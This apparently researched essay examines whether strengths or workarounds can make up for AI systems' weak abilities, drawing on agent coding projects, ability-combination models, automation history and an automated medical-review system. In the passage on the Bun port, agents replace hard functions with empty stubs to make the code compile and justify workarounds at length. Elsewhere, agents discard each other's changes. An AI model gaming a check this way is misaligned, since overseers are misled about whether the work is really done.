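The other project, OpenAI's own, started with an empty repository, the store that holds a program's files and their history. Codex set up the basic structure with GPT-5, the model that scored zero for memory storage. Five months later, the repository contained about a million lines of code. Three engineers directed the work, which went through about 1,500 pull requests. Newer models may have done some of the later work, and the engineers knew what the product was for without looking it up in a file. Even so, a project begun with GPT-5 kept building on its earlier work for months.

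| Project | Result | Time | AI agents and cost | People | Starting material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun port | About 780,000 lines | 11 days | About 64 at peak, $165,000 | One engineer monitoring | Old program and tests |
| Copilot port | Over 800,000 lines | 14.5 weeks | About $120,000 | One lead engineer, colleagues reviewing | Old program |
| Fermat proof | 13 million lines | 11 days | Dozens, 6 billion output tokens | One researcher, occasional instructions | Published proof, Lean library |
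| C compiler | 100,000 lines | Nearly 2,000 sessions | 16, $20,000 | Little intervention during the work | Definition of the C language |
| OpenAI's product | About a million lines | Five months | Codex, initially with GPT-5 | Three engineers | A few templates |

The three projects priced in dollars cost between 15 and 21 cents per line of code. The compiler, at 20 cents, was no more expensive than the Bun port, so having no existing program to work from doesn't seem to have raised the cost much. Lines of code are a crude measure, though, and the projects used different models.

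Much other work leaves a thinner record than programming does. A sales manager may learn over several lunches that a client always exaggerates its budget, and never write this down. An AI system that took over from the manager would have little to read, and no test would reveal its mistake if it believed the client's figures. Accounting is closer to programming, because an accountant's files show what a client earned, how the accountant treated each item and whether the totals agree. An AI system that took over the accounts could learn the job by reading those files, as the programming agents did.

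### Separating memory from everything else

These projects contradict the assumption that if the model scores zero, the whole system does too. It is harder to tell how much of their success came from the external record. Companies have more reason to describe successful projects than failed ones, so the list is also little help in estimating how often such projects fail.

In the Fermat project, the agents failed before Peng introduced Prove2Me and succeeded afterwards. Anthropic credits the platform's map of theorems with "mitigating memory degradation". But Prove2Me also made Lean run faster, let agents search for theorems by description and helped them divide up the work. Even agents with perfect memories would have needed a way to find out what dozens of others had just proved. The early attempts still supplied about 7% of the finished proof, excluding routine code.

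GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a cleaner comparison because only the scaffold changed. But in that test the agent needed only its own recent reasoning, and didn't have to find one relevant decision among several months of decisions by other people.

A more direct experiment would compare three groups of agents, all using the same model on the same series of related tasks. The first group would keep its notes, the second would lose them after every session, and the third would receive notes of equal length from an unrelated project. The third group is needed because extra text can change a model's behaviour whatever it contains. If only the agents that kept their notes did better on the tenth task than on the first, the notes would be passing useful information from one task to the next. At the price of the C compiler, one full-size run per group would cost about $60,000 in total,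 but a reliable result would need several runs per group.

### Notes that nobody acts on

One of the faults in the Bun port shows how a written record can fail. Bun keeps a list of file names in blocks of a fixed size. In the port, this size was set to 64, with a comment saying that the value was a placeholder until a later phase supplied the proper one. It was never updated. Although Bun's tests all passed, the number of file names it could handle had fallen from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

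The information was in the right file, but no agent returned to it at the right time. Remembering to do something when the occasion arises is called prospective memory, and Burnell and colleagues list it as a separate part of memory. A comment in a program is a poor reminder because it works only if someone happens to open the file.

The proof assistant Lean has a keyword, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof. Its checker can report every place where the keyword occurs, so nobody has to remember which parts are unfinished. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the project, confirms that no `sorry` remains in the finished proof.

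Notes can also contradict each other or stop being useful. Burnell and colleagues count forgetting as a useful ability, because a good memory has to discard information that is outdated, wrong or irrelevant. People do some of this without trying, but information stays in a file until someone deletes it. Before the translation of Bun began, Sumner had agents check the porting guide and the data table against each other to remove conflicting advice. That was manageable for two documents and an 11-day project. A company with ten years of notes from many teams would need to do it continually, and an agent that found two conflicting instructions might be unable to determine which was current.

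Files create another problem when many agents share them. About two minutes into the main translation of Bun, one agent set aside all unsaved changes, another brought them back and a third discarded them. Sumner stopped this by forbidding the commands they had used. Giving each agent a better memory would not have prevented the problem, because the agents were overwriting each other's work.

### Remembering facts and acquiring skills

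Files are well suited to storing facts, such as which theorems have proofs or what a customer asked for last week. They may be less suited to skills, since someone can know all the rules of the road and still drive badly. Burnell and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people's ability to learn skills can be separated from their ability to learn facts.

Anthropic's agents ran on fixed weights, as Amodei said in early 2026, so each new session started with the same skills as the first. Sumner's agents had no more skill at Rust on the eleventh day than on the first, but they had better instructions and a program that mostly worked.

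Better instructions can still replace some of what people learn by practice. When Sumner asked the agents to get the program to compile, they replaced some of the difficult functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify awkward workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within a few hours. Engineers usually develop this kind of judgement over years, and Patel doubts that notes can convey it. Here one sentence was enough, probably because the model already knew how to write better code and only needed to be told when a shortcut was unacceptable.

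The new rule also reached every reviewing agent at once, whereas each member of a human team would have had to hear it and get used to it. But Sumner noticed the bad habit and wrote the rule, so the episode is good evidence that agents can apply a lesson and weaker evidence that they can work one out from their own experience.

Some skills are much harder to put into a rule. A film editor may know that a joke needs a pause after it but be unable to say how long. Notes could include examples instead. Thirty seconds of speech is about 75 words, or 100 tokens, so a thousand passages of that length, each before and after editing, would take up about 200,000 tokens, a fifth of a million-token window. The transcripts would leave out the length of the pauses unless someone added it. Even with all the examples in its context, a model might copy the most obvious cuts and miss what makes them work.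 The software projects provide little evidence about this, because their tests check whether a program runs correctly, and there is no similar test for whether a joke is funny.

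## Whether a strong ability can stand in for a weak one

Notes and files make up for poor memory by keeping information outside the model. A system can also make up for a weakness with one of its own strengths. For instance, a model that reads well but interprets images poorly may do better with a written description of a picture than with the picture. How much this helps depends on how the abilities combine in the task.

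### Adding abilities or multiplying chances

Psychologists who design tests have two standard models for questions that require more than one ability. In the compensatory model, the abilities add up, and the total determines the chance of success. In the conjunctive model, each ability has its own chance of being good enough, and these chances multiply. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, give formulas for both. With two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, they are

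Compensatory: P = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d)

Conjunctive: P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here *d* is the difficulty of the whole question, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are its difficulties for the two abilities, and the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a chance between 0 and 1.

Suppose a system has abilities of +3 and −3, and every difficulty is zero. In the compensatory model the abilities cancel out, so the chance of success is 50%. In the conjunctive model the chance of success is the product of the separate chances, 95.3% and 4.7%, which is about 4.5%.

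| Abilities | Compensatory | Conjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| +3 and −3 | 50% | 4.5% |
| +6 and −3 (strong ability improved) | 95% | 4.7% |
| +3 and 0 (weak ability improved) | 95% | 48% |

Under the conjunctive model, improving the strong ability barely helps. Lowering the task's demand on the weak ability by three points would help as much as improving that ability by three points. Many workarounds change the task in this way.

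Sometimes either ability is enough by itself. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of recognising a person by face or by voice. With the same abilities of +3 and −3, recognition fails only if both methods fail, so the chance of success is 1 − (0.047 × 0.953), or about 95.5%. This is far better than the compensatory model's 50%, because a blurred photograph doesn't make a voice harder to recognise. But the system must be able to tell which method to trust when they disagree.

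### The same puzzles as pictures and as text

Raven's Progressive Matrices is an intelligence test in which people complete patterns of shapes. Khoja and Hiscott report that in 2025 the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text descriptions instead of pictures. The change to text raised their scores from below most people's to above most people's.

The gap can be much larger. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a set that is easy for most people. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In the text version, a number represents each cell's colour.

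| Solver | Text | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | not tested |

The picture scores are very low partly because an answer counts only if the whole grid is right. A model that got each cell right 99% of the time, independently, would get a whole 100-cell grid right only 37% of the time. The models also often misjudged the size of the grid. Access to Python let them measure it with image-analysis software, which helped o3 a lot and the others very little.

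Beger and colleagues also asked models for the rule behind each answer. Many of the rules that models gave for pictures were the intended ones, even when the finished grid was wrong, so the picture scores understate the models' reasoning. The text scores overstate it. One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects. Working from text, Gemini sorted the objects by size and then by the number representing their colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. The colour numbers were arbitrary, and a person looking at the picture would not have seen them. Text therefore helped the models perceive the grids but also introduced patterns irrelevant to the puzzle.

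Pictures can still be useful alongside text. In a method from *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025), the model works out an answer from text, software draws that answer, and the model checks whether the drawing fits the pattern in the examples. The paper's methods raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on similar puzzles by up to 7.25 percentage points. So a model that is too poor at vision to solve a puzzle from pictures may still be able to use them to catch some of its mistakes.

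These puzzles suit substitution unusually well because each picture comes from a table of numbers that the tester can give the AI system instead. But if the sender of a scanned delivery note no longer has the original file, someone has to turn the scan into text. If the AI system does this, it needs the same vision that the text was meant to replace.

### Operating a computer without looking at the screen

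Software often has a text version of what it shows on screen. An agent can look at screenshots and click, or it can type commands, call a program's interface directly, or read the labels programs provide for blind users' screen readers. These labels can contain information that a screenshot lacks. *Tactile* (2026) gives the example that a screenshot with the word "Send" usually doesn't show whether the word belongs to a button that currently works.

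Two comparisons from 2026 nevertheless found that agents at first did better using the screen. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) set 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, with the same goals and checks for both kinds of agent. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) used OSWorld-Verified, a version of the computer-use benchmark that Amodei cited to Patel.

| Test | Agent | Screen | Commands | Commands, revised figure |
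|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440 desktop tasks | Best of each kind | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% (after adding skills) |
| OSWorld-Verified | GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 54.0% | 71.8% (after an audit) |
| OSWorld-Verified | Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 49.9% | 68.5% (after an audit) |

In the 440 tasks, the agents that used commands failed largely because they lacked a command for something the task required. Once the researchers added the missing skills, these agents overtook the ones that used the screen. The researchers guided these additions with the same checks that graded the tasks, so the gain would probably be smaller on new tasks. OSWorld's tasks were meant for agents that use the screen, so agents that use commands may be at a disadvantage.

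Direct access lets an agent work around weak vision, but only where applications provide it. Many important applications have incomplete interfaces for other programs or none that an agent can use, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), which recommends using direct calls where they are adequate and the screen elsewhere. Labels on interface elements are also often missing. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examined 17 million elements and found labels on about 18% of those in a 2017 collection and 57% of those in a 2024 collection. The collections cover different apps and platforms, so the difference doesn't measure progress. In both, coverage was worst for the controls where users enter information, which an agent needs to fill in a form.

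Agents also need substitutes for precise clicking less than they used to. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, point out that two years earlier, agents clicked so imprecisely that they relied on numbered overlays or a separate model to find their targets. The researchers tested Gemini Flash models on four kinds of task, such as finding the way through a building and marking objects in a video. The models acted either by clicking or by calling the same operations as text. The two methods scored within four points of each other on every task, and clicking scored higher on two. The models had to interpret images either way, so this shows only that clicking is no longer much of a handicap, at least in software the researchers built for the test.

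### Looking facts up and checking proofs

A model with unreliable recall can search for facts instead. GPT-5 did poorly on SimpleQA without internet access, but that result doesn't show how often it would be wrong with a search engine. In One Useful Thing, Mollick informally observed that hallucinations were very rare when he had AI systems make slides from material he supplied.

Searching has several steps, and each has to go right. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model can recall the answers to 60% of a firm's questions. A search finds the right page for 90% of them, and the model reads the page correctly 98% of the time. Searching therefore lets it answer 88% of the questions correctly. If the model falls back on recall whenever the search finds nothing, the total rises to 94%. The total would probably be lower in practice, because a fact that is hard to find online is likely to be rare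 in the training data too.

The model also has to search at the right time. It may not search when it is confident in a wrong answer, so search makes up for poor recall best when the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. A firm can avoid this problem by making the model search every time, but the answers will be slower and more expensive. Pages can still be out of date or wrong, so a firm that cannot tolerate any errors needs someone to check the answers.

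A proof assistant such as Lean, which Anthropic's agents used for Fermat's Last Theorem, rejects a proof that depends on a misremembered fact. It doesn't supply the correct fact, but the model can try again without anyone relying on the mistake. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the model needs ten attempts on average, and 44 for a 99% chance of at least one valid proof. At a hypothetical $2 an attempt, a valid proof would cost $20 on average. Paying for more attempts then makes success more likely, provided each attempt has some chance of success and the model doesn't repeat the same mistake every time.

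A proof checker such as Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement it was given. If a model recalls a theorem incorrectly and writes down an easier one, it may produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. Most facts people ask about, such as the date of a contract, can't be checked this way, so a person or a program has to compare them with a source.

### Slides written as code

AI companies wanted their systems to make presentations before image generation was good enough to draw a whole slide. The systems were already good at programming, so they wrote code that built each slide from text and shapes. In December 2025 Mollick asked Claude to summarise one of his books in slides made this way. He thought the model was very smart but the slides were a little dull, because anything on them had to be written as code.

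Mollick then tried Google's NotebookLM, which used a new image generator, Nano Banana Pro, to create each slide as a single picture. It could produce slides that looked hand-drawn or imitated 1980s punk. He notes that AI systems had been able to do the intellectually demanding part, choosing and summarising the material, for more than a year. On his account, image generation was what limited the quality of the slides, although the code had made it possible to produce slides without it. The two products used different language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of image generation.

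Users could edit the older method's slides but not the new ones, each of which was a picture, though Mollick expected a fix soon. A finance team that updates the same figures every week might reasonably have preferred dull slides that it could correct.

### Which model fits the data

Researchers can test the two models by rating what each question demands, measuring a system's abilities, and predicting which questions it will get right. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales. The scales include logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, and how long the task would take a person. A system's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a system has an ability of 2 on a scale and a question demands 4, the researchers would predict failure and could explain why.

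They then tried to predict the results of 15 language models with a simple formula. The formula calculates a chance of success for each ability, adds a term for how easy the answer is to guess, and combines them with a generalised mean, the family of averages that Fourati used. To judge the predictions, they measured how often a question the model got right had a higher predicted score than one it got wrong. Random predictions would give 0.5.

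| Way of combining the chances | Prediction score |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.738 |
| In between (exponent 0.25) | 0.757 |
| Ordinary average | 0.741 |

The geometric mean ranks questions in the same order as multiplying the chances would. Since the prediction score depends only on the ranking, the geometric mean is a fair substitute for the conjunctive model here. The best rule lets strengths partly make up for weaknesses, but less than an ordinary average does.

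The differences are small. A trained predictor given only three facts about each question (how unusual it was, how long, and how hard to guess) scored 0.742, about as well as the formula did with all 18 abilities. A predictor trained on all the ratings reached about 0.84. The abilities evidently combine differently from question to question, in ways a single exponent cannot describe.

Among the individual models, though, the geometric mean predicted better than the ordinary average for five of the seven most accurate, but for only one of the other eight. We would expect this if strong models tend to fail because one ability falls short, while weak models fall short in several at once. The pattern also resembles Kremer's result that a single weak task matters more when the others go well. However, fifteen models, several from the same families, are too few to be confident about it.

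Evidence from planning gives more support to the conjunctive model. Huang and colleagues tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 planning problems of eight types. They scored several statistical models by their error in predicting held-out answers, so lower is better. A model with one general planning ability scored 0.357, a compensatory model with two abilities 0.353, and a conjunctive model with two abilities 0.325.

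One of the two abilities is working out which actions are possible and what each would change. The other is working out whether a goal can be reached and which steps every route to it must include. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely changed the second. A scaffold that tracked the search in files gave no higher overall accuracy than ordinary step-by-step reasoning for seven of the eight models that could use it.

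The statistical comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the compensatory model was unlikely to fit better. It adds the two abilities, so each AI system has a single total that applies to every problem, much as if it had only one ability. *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) describes a more flexible version that lets each problem give the abilities different weights, which might have fitted the answers much better. The finding that improvements in one ability left the hardest problems of the other kind unsolved is better evidence that a weak ability limits an AI system.

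If planning does work this way, weak planning could affect many kinds of work. The employees whom Prunty and colleagues surveyed gave planning one of the highest weights in nearly every activity, and planning actions was among the weakest abilities of the six AI systems they profiled. Gemini 3.1 Pro was far better at it than the other five, so the weakness may not last. Prunty and colleagues estimated these profiles with a rule fairly close to the weakest link, but they chose it because it worked well on simulated agents that followed the same rule. They leave open whether real tasks follow it.

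*Beyond Scores* (2026) uses a small neural network to learn from past results how the abilities combine, instead of choosing between the two models. The only restriction is that a higher ability can never lower the predicted chance of success. With this method, abilities could turn out to compensate for one another in one kind of question but not in another.

None of the 18 scales used by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues measures whether a system keeps information between sessions, and benchmark questions usually contain everything the system needs. Their results are therefore evidence about abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, but they can't show whether anything makes up for missing long-term memory.

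### Whether AI abilities rise together

If AI abilities rose together as people's do, few systems would have both a great strength and a great weakness, and there would be little reason to ask whether the strength could make up for the weakness.

Factor analyses of language models disagree about how many factors underlie their abilities. Ilić and Gignac found one general factor, while an earlier analysis by Burnell and others found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, who describe the earlier analysis, point out that such results can change within months because they depend on which models and tests the researchers include. Human populations are much more stable. Prunty and colleagues found that the six systems they studied had similarly shaped ability profiles, with larger differences between abilities than between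 systems. Models can therefore all improve and still share the same weaknesses.

Even a strong correlation between two abilities wouldn't show that one can replace the other. Children who read well are often good at arithmetic too, but they can't use their reading skill to add up a column of figures. In AI systems, abilities may be correlated just because companies with more computing power and better data improve many of them at once.

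Factor analysis can't show how long-term memory storage relates to other abilities while every system tested scores zero on it, because a score that never varies has no correlation with anything. Researchers can study the relationship only when some systems score above zero and others don't.

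## Whether work can be reorganised around a missing ability

Sometimes a firm can change the work so that it no longer needs the missing ability. Cars can't cross rough ground, so people have levelled and paved a lot of it. In 2014 the economist David Autor called this approach environmental control, which means simplifying the surroundings until a limited machine can work in them. Robots install windscreens in car factories, where each new car arrives in a known position with a clean frame. Repair firms used technicians for the same job, because every broken windscreen is different.

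The inference from GPT-5's zero for memory storage assumes that firms won't do anything like this and that work will keep requiring memory as it does now.

### Bringing the shelves to the workers

Autor's clearest example is the warehouse system made by Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought. In an ordinary warehouse, workers walk and climb among the shelves to find each item in an order. A robot that replaced them would have to recognise thousands of products and grip each one without damaging it, and in 2014 no affordable robot could.

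Kiva's robots only move shelves across a flat floor, so workers still grip the items but no longer walk to fetch them. When a customer places an order, software sends a low robot to the right shelves. The robot drives underneath them, lifts them and carries them to the packing area, where a laser pointer shows a worker which item to take. The worker boxes the item, labels it and drops it into a chute.

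Suppose a worker spends 70 seconds walking to each item and 20 seconds picking and packing it, which makes 40 items an hour. If robots bring the shelves to the worker, only the 20 seconds remain, and the worker can handle 180. Output per worker more than quadruples without the robots getting any better at gripping. Faster robots would then add nothing, because the worker would still need 20 seconds for each item.

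The laser pointer also means that workers don't have to remember where anything is. A firm could do something similar for an AI system. For the firm that answers letters from long-standing customers, the hard part was finding out what it had promised them. It could print its promises at the bottom of every letter and ask customers to send that page back with their reply. The AI system could then read the promise without needing a clerk or a search tool to find it. This would work only for promises made after the change, and only if customers returned the page.

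Environmental control fails when the surroundings stop matching what the engineers prepared for. Google's self-driving car of 2014 compared what its sensors detected with detailed maps that people had corrected by hand. If it met an unexpected detour or a police officer directing traffic, it signalled for a person to take over. The letter-writing system would have the same problem with a customer who complained by telephone.

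### The task at the centre of the telephone business

Connecting telephone calls looks easier to automate than picking goods. Operators joined two lines by hand, and a mechanical switch could do the same by March 1889. Yet AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and didn't complete the conversion until June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island, off California. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) try to explain why this took almost ninety years.

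An automatic switch could connect two telephone lines, but it couldn't understand a spoken request or note who should pay for the call, as an operator could. AT&T had built its equipment, prices, accounting, billing and customer service around operators handling every call. If it replaced them, it would have to change all of these, and its customers would need new telephones and have to learn to dial. The company was already testing automatic switches in the 1900s, but Feigenbaum and Gross find that automation began only after AT&T had adapted the switches and the business to each other.

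The term "integral task" refers to a task that interacts with nearly everything else a firm does. Other tasks are much easier to separate. Farmers adopted hybrid seed corn quickly because they could grow it in much the same way as the old seed. Barcode scanners were in between. A shop could install one at the till, but to get the full benefit it needed inventory software and suppliers who printed barcodes on their packaging.

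Interdependence explains the delay before 1919 better than it explains the 59 years that followed, because by 1919 AT&T knew what it had to change. Feigenbaum and Gross think the rest of the delay was mainly due to cost, since automatic switching paid only in large markets. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. An exchange with 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible pairs, while one with 100,000 has about five billion. Operators therefore became slower and more expensive as an exchange grew, and by the 1920s they made up more than half of the workforce at AT&T, the country's largest employer. Machines slowed the rise in costs, but in small towns costs had never risen much, so there was little to save. Automation spread to smaller places as the switches improved and the local markets grew.

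AT&T is an informative case because several common explanations for the delay don't apply to it. It had plenty of capital, knew the technology well and manufactured its own equipment. Feigenbaum and Gross also doubt that regulation caused the delay. As a regulated monopoly, AT&T may have been less eager to cut costs, but regulators allowed it to earn a return on its investments, which gave it a reason to buy expensive machinery. We can't tell from one company how common such delays are.

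Using census records and the dates when cities changed over between 1910 and 1940, Feigenbaum and Gross find that AT&T then employed fewer operators in those cities but more electrical engineers, mechanics, managers and service inspectors. Each manager also supervised fewer people on average. The new system needed different human abilities, and AT&T had to hire people who had them.

The AT&T case shows that a firm may take decades to reorganise its work, even with a strong reason to do so. But it gives little support to the idea that the weakest ability limits usefulness, because machines could connect calls long before AT&T used them widely. An AI system with excellent memory might face a similar delay if the job it was meant to take over was tied to everything else in the firm.

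### Why the order of the steps matters

Two jobs that need a missing ability equally often can differ greatly in how hard they are to automate, depending on when they need it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps, all of which are necessary, as in the weak-link models. A person can do a step themselves, or have an AI system do it and check the result. If the AI system can do several steps in a row, it can use the result of each step in the next, and the person checks only the final result. The paper calls such a run of steps an AI chain.

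One example is a data scientist who decides on a question, finds the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. An AI system could do the middle three steps as one chain, and the data scientist would check only the report. Checking would take the same time however many steps the chain had, but each added step would add another chance of failure.

In an invented example, a job has six steps that each take a person ten minutes. The AI system can do four of them perfectly and can't do the other two at all. The table compares a version of the job where those two steps come last with one where they come second and fifth. In both versions, the firm uses the AI system only where that saves time.

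| Order of the steps | All by hand | Each check takes 6 minutes | Each check takes 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, strong, strong, strong, weak, weak | 60 minutes | 26 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Strong, weak, strong, strong, weak, strong | 60 minutes | 38 minutes | 52 minutes |

With 12-minute checks, the AI system saves 28 minutes in the first job and only 8 in the second. When a strong step stands alone between weak ones, checking the AI system's work takes longer than doing the step by hand, so the worker does it by hand. In the second job, the worker therefore does four steps by hand, even though the AI system is weak at only two. A capability profile or a count of the steps that AI can do would be the same for both jobs.

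Fixing a weak step also saves more time when the weak steps are scattered. Suppose the AI system learns to do the earlier weak step with an 80% chance of success, and the worker has it repeat the whole chain whenever the check finds a mistake. On average that takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts, or 15 minutes of checking. In the scattered job, the first four steps become a single chain, and the total falls from 52 minutes to 35. In the clustered job, the chain gains one step, and the total falls from 32 minutes to 25.

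A person is still better than the AI system at that step alone, because doing it by hand takes ten minutes and checking the AI system's work takes fifteen. The firm gives it to the AI system anyway, because having a person do a step in the middle would break the chain. Economists usually expect each step to go to whoever has the comparative advantage in it, but Demirer and colleagues show that this rule can fail when steps are chained.

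The gains also come in jumps. In the scattered job, it is quicker to leave the work as it was unless the AI system can do the weak step at least 37.5% of the time. A firm could see no benefit as a model improved from 5% to 35%, then reorganise the whole job after one more release. If the firm judged the value of better memory by the early improvements, it would conclude that memory hardly mattered.

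The model favours long chains by assuming that checking a report takes the same time however many steps the AI system did to produce it. In practice, someone reading a well-written report may have to look at the data to notice that the AI system used last year's figures. If each extra step in a chain added three minutes to the check, the clustered job would take 41 minutes and the other 55, a difference of 14 minutes instead of 20.

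Demirer and colleagues combined a US government database of the tasks in each occupation with people's ratings of which tasks AI could help with, and with Anthropic's data on what people used Claude for. They used a GPT model to put each occupation's tasks in order. The tasks people gave to AI tended to be next to each other. Among occupations with the same share of tasks AI could help with, AI did substantially less of the work where those tasks were scattered. When similar tasks appeared in different occupations, AI was more likely to do them where it also did the neighbouring tasks.

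The last comparison is the most persuasive because it holds the kind of step roughly constant. The findings fit the theory, but they don't rule out simpler explanations. Neighbouring steps often use the same files and software, so someone who has already opened Claude for one step may use it for the next out of convenience. The order of the steps is also only a language model's guess, and many jobs have no fixed order.

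Demirer and colleagues contrast lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can leave background research, examples and draft slides to an AI system and check them all together before the lecture. A tutor does similar tasks between questions to a student, and the student's answers determine what should come next. The same distinction applies to memory. An accountant may need a client's history once, at the start of a job, and can put it in the instructions, whereas Patel's video editors need to know his audience at every cut.

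Some firms can reorder a job so that the steps requiring the ability an AI lacks are grouped together instead of scattered throughout. A law firm could have a person ask a client every question about past dealings at the first meeting, and leave the drafting until afterwards. A tutor can't do this, because most of the questions depend on the student's previous answer.

### Twelve medical reviews in two days

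Systematic reviews of medical research are a good test of what happens when an AI system can do nearly all of a job. To write one, researchers search for every study on a question, decide which are relevant, copy out the results and combine them statistically. This typically takes more than a year. Cao and colleagues (2025) built a system called otto-SR and used it to repeat and update 12 reviews published by Cochrane, which is known for rigorous reviews. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, they report that otto-SR did in two days what would take people about 12 work-years.

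otto-SR's *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the project's own page, describes the steps. A person uploads the list of articles that a search has found. One model turns the PDF files into structured text, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decides which articles are relevant, and another OpenAI model, o3-mini-high, extracts the data. This is environmental control too, because the models that make the judgements never have to deal with the layout of a printed page. They don't need to remember one article to judge the next either, as every article faces the same written criteria. The system was working before GPT-5 came out.

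In tests on earlier reviews, otto-SR did better than pairs of graduate-level researchers at two of the most laborious tasks.

| Measure | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant articles kept | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant articles rejected | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

A revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that otto-SR screened 146,276 citations for the 12 Cochrane reviews and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals. Some of the extra studies may be newer than the original reviews, since otto-SR was also updating them. Otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review, with an upper quartile of 0.25. By the usual way of calculating quartiles, this means it wrongly excluded no studies in nine of the reviews and at least one in each of the other three. The new data made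 results statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in one.

The revised abstract makes weaker claims about how much the system did alone. The first version concluded that language models could conduct reviews "autonomously" and with "superhuman performance". The revision omits both phrases and the two-day figure, and adds that two people reviewed every discrepancy. Cao still gave the two-day figure and called the performance superhuman in a May 2026 conference abstract.

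That human checking could make the reviews take much longer than two days, but it would use up little of the labour that otto-SR saved. If otto-SR wrongly kept 2.1% of irrelevant articles, as in the earlier test, about 3,000 would get through from a list of 146,276. If two people each spent a hypothetical five minutes on every such article, removing them would take about 512 hours in total, or more than six weeks per person. That is only about 2% of 12 work-years. The true number of hours may well be lower, because the earlier test treated the original reviewers' decisions as correct and so penalised otto-SR for finding any relevant study they had missed.

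Mollick writes in One Useful Thing that this same system couldn't email researchers for unpublished data or open supplementary files. He attributes less than 1% of the errors to these gaps, but concludes that nobody can fully automate the process until an AI system can do both.

The emails are a binding constraint for a team that wants no people involved at all, but a team that just wants more reviews could probably have a person handle them in little time. If 20 of the 114 studies had missing data and each took someone 15 minutes, the work would take five hours for all 12 reviews. An engineer could also give the AI system an email account. The system would have to follow up weeks later, but a calendar could supply the reminder and the email thread would contain the original request.

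Waiting for answers would take longer than writing the emails. If a researcher took three weeks to reply, a two-day review would take 23 days. A better model wouldn't shorten this wait, but a team could publish the review at once and revise it when the data arrived. Many researchers never answer. Sinopoulou, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Primary author contact for systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, found that almost half of those contacted responded. They also found that most review teams don't ask for data, partly because they lack the time. People therefore usually skip the task that supposedly keeps them in the process, but they would have more time for it if otto-SR took over the screening.

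However, a count of errors may understate the value of the missing data. Researchers are less likely to publish trials in which a treatment failed, so a few unpublished results could change a review's conclusion more than many small mistakes in copying numbers. In that case, the time spent on emails would be among the most valuable in the review, and the best response would still be to pay a person to handle them.

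### More ways to do the work in the long run

A firm usually fits a new AI system into its existing jobs. Demirer and colleagues treat this as the short run, in which job descriptions, skills and wages are fixed and AI saves time only within each job. In the long run, the firm can move steps between jobs, hire people with different skills and choose chains that cross the old job boundaries. For instance, it might replace several specialists with one less specialised worker who checks a long chain, which would also reduce the time lost in handing work from one person to another.

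With more time, firms can also invent new ways of working. Suppose the only known way to handle an insurance claim takes one hour of a person's time and one unit of AI. A firm with 100 hours of staff time can handle 100 claims, however much AI it buys. Then someone finds a method that takes half an hour and two units of AI, and later one that takes a quarter of an hour and four units.

| Units of AI | Claims with the original method | Claims with the best of the three methods |
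|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 400 | 100 | 200 |
| 1,600 | 100 | 400 |

With any one method, extra AI is useless without the right amount of staff time. But a firm that can switch between methods doubles its output each time it quadruples its AI. An economist studying the firm would see no substitution between people and AI over a month, but a lot over twenty years.

Jones, who later built the weak-link model of growth with Tonetti, made this argument about capital and labour in a 2005 paper on the shape of production functions. He showed that if the quality of new techniques follows a Pareto distribution, the long-run elasticity of substitution is one, even though it is well below one for any single technique. The three methods in the table follow the same pattern. At an elasticity of one, no single input puts a ceiling on output.

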